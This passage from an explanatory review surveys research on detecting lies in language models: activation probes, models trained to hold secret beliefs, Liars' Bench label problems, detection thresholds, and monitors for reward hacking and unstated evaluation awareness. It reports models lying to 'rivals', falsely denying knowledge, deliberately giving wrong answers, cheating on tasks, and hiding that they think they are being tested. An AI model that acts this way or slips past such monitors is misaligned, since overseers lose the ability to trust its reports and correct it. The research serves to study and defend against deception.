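The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so its success may not be due entirely to the mixture of allies and rivals. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may simply read a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this by making the model work out the bit from a comparison of two quantities. A mixed probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying, but the model in that test lied to rivals only some of the time. It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probe finds, because pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

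Comparing prompts or training stages is also risky because a change in the probe can look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded orders to deceive rivals. With a new probe trained on ally trials for each wording, the AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe, trained once under a separate wording and kept fixed, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so much of the apparent change in the model came from changing the probe. For one wording, both probes were right on every ally trial but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

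Jayabahu's remedy is to include labelled lies in the training data. A developer whose model has never been caught lying doesn't have any.

### Lies that training puts into a model

Researchers can create their own examples of lying by training a model to lie, but then they have to show that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may instead have changed its belief or taught it an automatic response.

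Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to a dog whining at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door opened without having any idea what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a view of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. Smith and colleagues consider strategic deception, like the poker player's, the serious danger from advanced AI, and they argue that nobody has examples of it that are certain enough for testing a detector. They add that trying to detect statements the model knows are false, instead of deceptive intent, doesn't solve the problem, because one still has to know what the model believes.

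The actions of people and animals help reveal their beliefs, but a model that only converses offers little except words. Cooney and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to keep secrets. One version believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but when asked directly, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, such versions acted on their belief 60 per cent of the time when built on the older Qwen model and 78 per cent when built on the newer one. An earlier version from another team, also meant to believe the user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time.

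The researchers compared detectors on these secrets and on lies that a prompt had asked for. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. The figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
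| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the choice of detection threshold. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still scores a lie higher than an honest answer three times in four, but its balanced accuracy is almost at chance. The team had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers, and this evidently doesn't suit the trained models. A developer would need examples of known lies to find a better threshold.

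The type of lie also matters. When the team put the secret about gender in the prompt instead of training it in, the "did you lie" probe scored 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors were close to chance even when the secret was in the prompt.

A fourth detector, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, read the suspect model's written reasoning and did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But the team had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models held their secret beliefs, and had discarded examples where the reasoning didn't show them. The test therefore favours a detector that reads the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, since proving that a model believes something it denies is already a kind of lie detection.

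In a test of prompted lies on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. However, the prompts in this test encourage the model either to be honest or to lie, and Von Klinski's control shows how much such a difference in prompts can help a probe. The better scores might therefore partly reflect how clearly capable models represent their instructions.

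Results were less encouraging from the start on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying model replies compiled by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes its basic rule, which counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. In another part of the collection, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer. Cooney and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill's kind of probe and the unrelated-questions method both performed near chance in many of the collection's settings.

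Some of those failures may be due to errors in the labels. In an early version of one setting, a user says that the correct answer would help to make a bioweapon and demands a single-letter answer. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose. This is an odd form of refusal, and a detector that didn't flag it as a lie would arguably be right. Kretschmar's team has since revised the setting, but Cooney and colleagues still found doubtful labels in it.

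Cooney and colleagues consider it far out of reach for lie detectors to support claims such as "this model does not have that goal" with at least 95 per cent confidence. Their weaker hope, which their results leave possible, is that a detector can help auditors as one tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not to lying specifically.

### Monitors in practice

The strong hope is even harder to meet when lies are rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a flaw in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7 per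 cent of its alarms would be correct. The probe could be a useful first filter for human reviewers, but an alarm alone would not justify accusing a model of lying.

Developers nevertheless want such tools more than before. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internals, has turned from seeking a full account of neural networks to work that can help safety now or within 18 months. One reason is a worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This trend threatens the detector that did best in Cooney and colleagues' tests. In Lindsey's account, monitors that inspect activations still need to be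 improved and evaluated as well as deployed, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It trains one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A lie detector needs this kind of access to unstated beliefs, although leaving a belief unstated isn't lying. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than honest description, the researchers checked their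 findings with other methods.

Other monitors could help a developer stop a model from cheating without determining what it believes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating on tasks, such as copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem. The company, which sells tools for studying models, found cheating in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by three open models. Its probes caught some cases that a reader of the models' written reasoning missed.

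### When someone else is lying

All of these lie detectors score the model's own statements. Detecting a lying user is a different problem, because whether the model represents a claim as true doesn't show whether the user believes it. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to tell her flatmate that the museum opens at nine, but the model correctly represents the opening time as ten. A detector that reads this representation marks her claim as false whether she is lying or has read an old leaflet. To distinguish the two cases, the model needs an estimate of what Dana believes. Models can form such estimates for characters in stories, but there a narrator says who saw what, whereas a lying user is unlikely to reveal that she has seen the correct time.

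A model deciding whether to use a press release needs to estimate its source's credibility, including how often the source is right about such things and what it stands to gain. A lie detector can't replace that estimate, because the author's sincerity may not be the most useful thing to know about a document. Stella's pupils can rely on her lesson about evolution although she doesn't believe it, but they shouldn't rely on a crank just because he is sincere.

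A monitor must also distinguish lies the model tells from lies it reports. One of the texts that most strongly activated Goodfire's cheating signal was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. The model wasn't cheating when it read that text. If a lie probe behaved the same way, a model could set it off by faithfully summarising a fraudster's letter. One could test for this with a sentence in which the model truthfully reports someone else's lie, such as "Dana told her flatmate nine, although she had read that the museum opens at ten".
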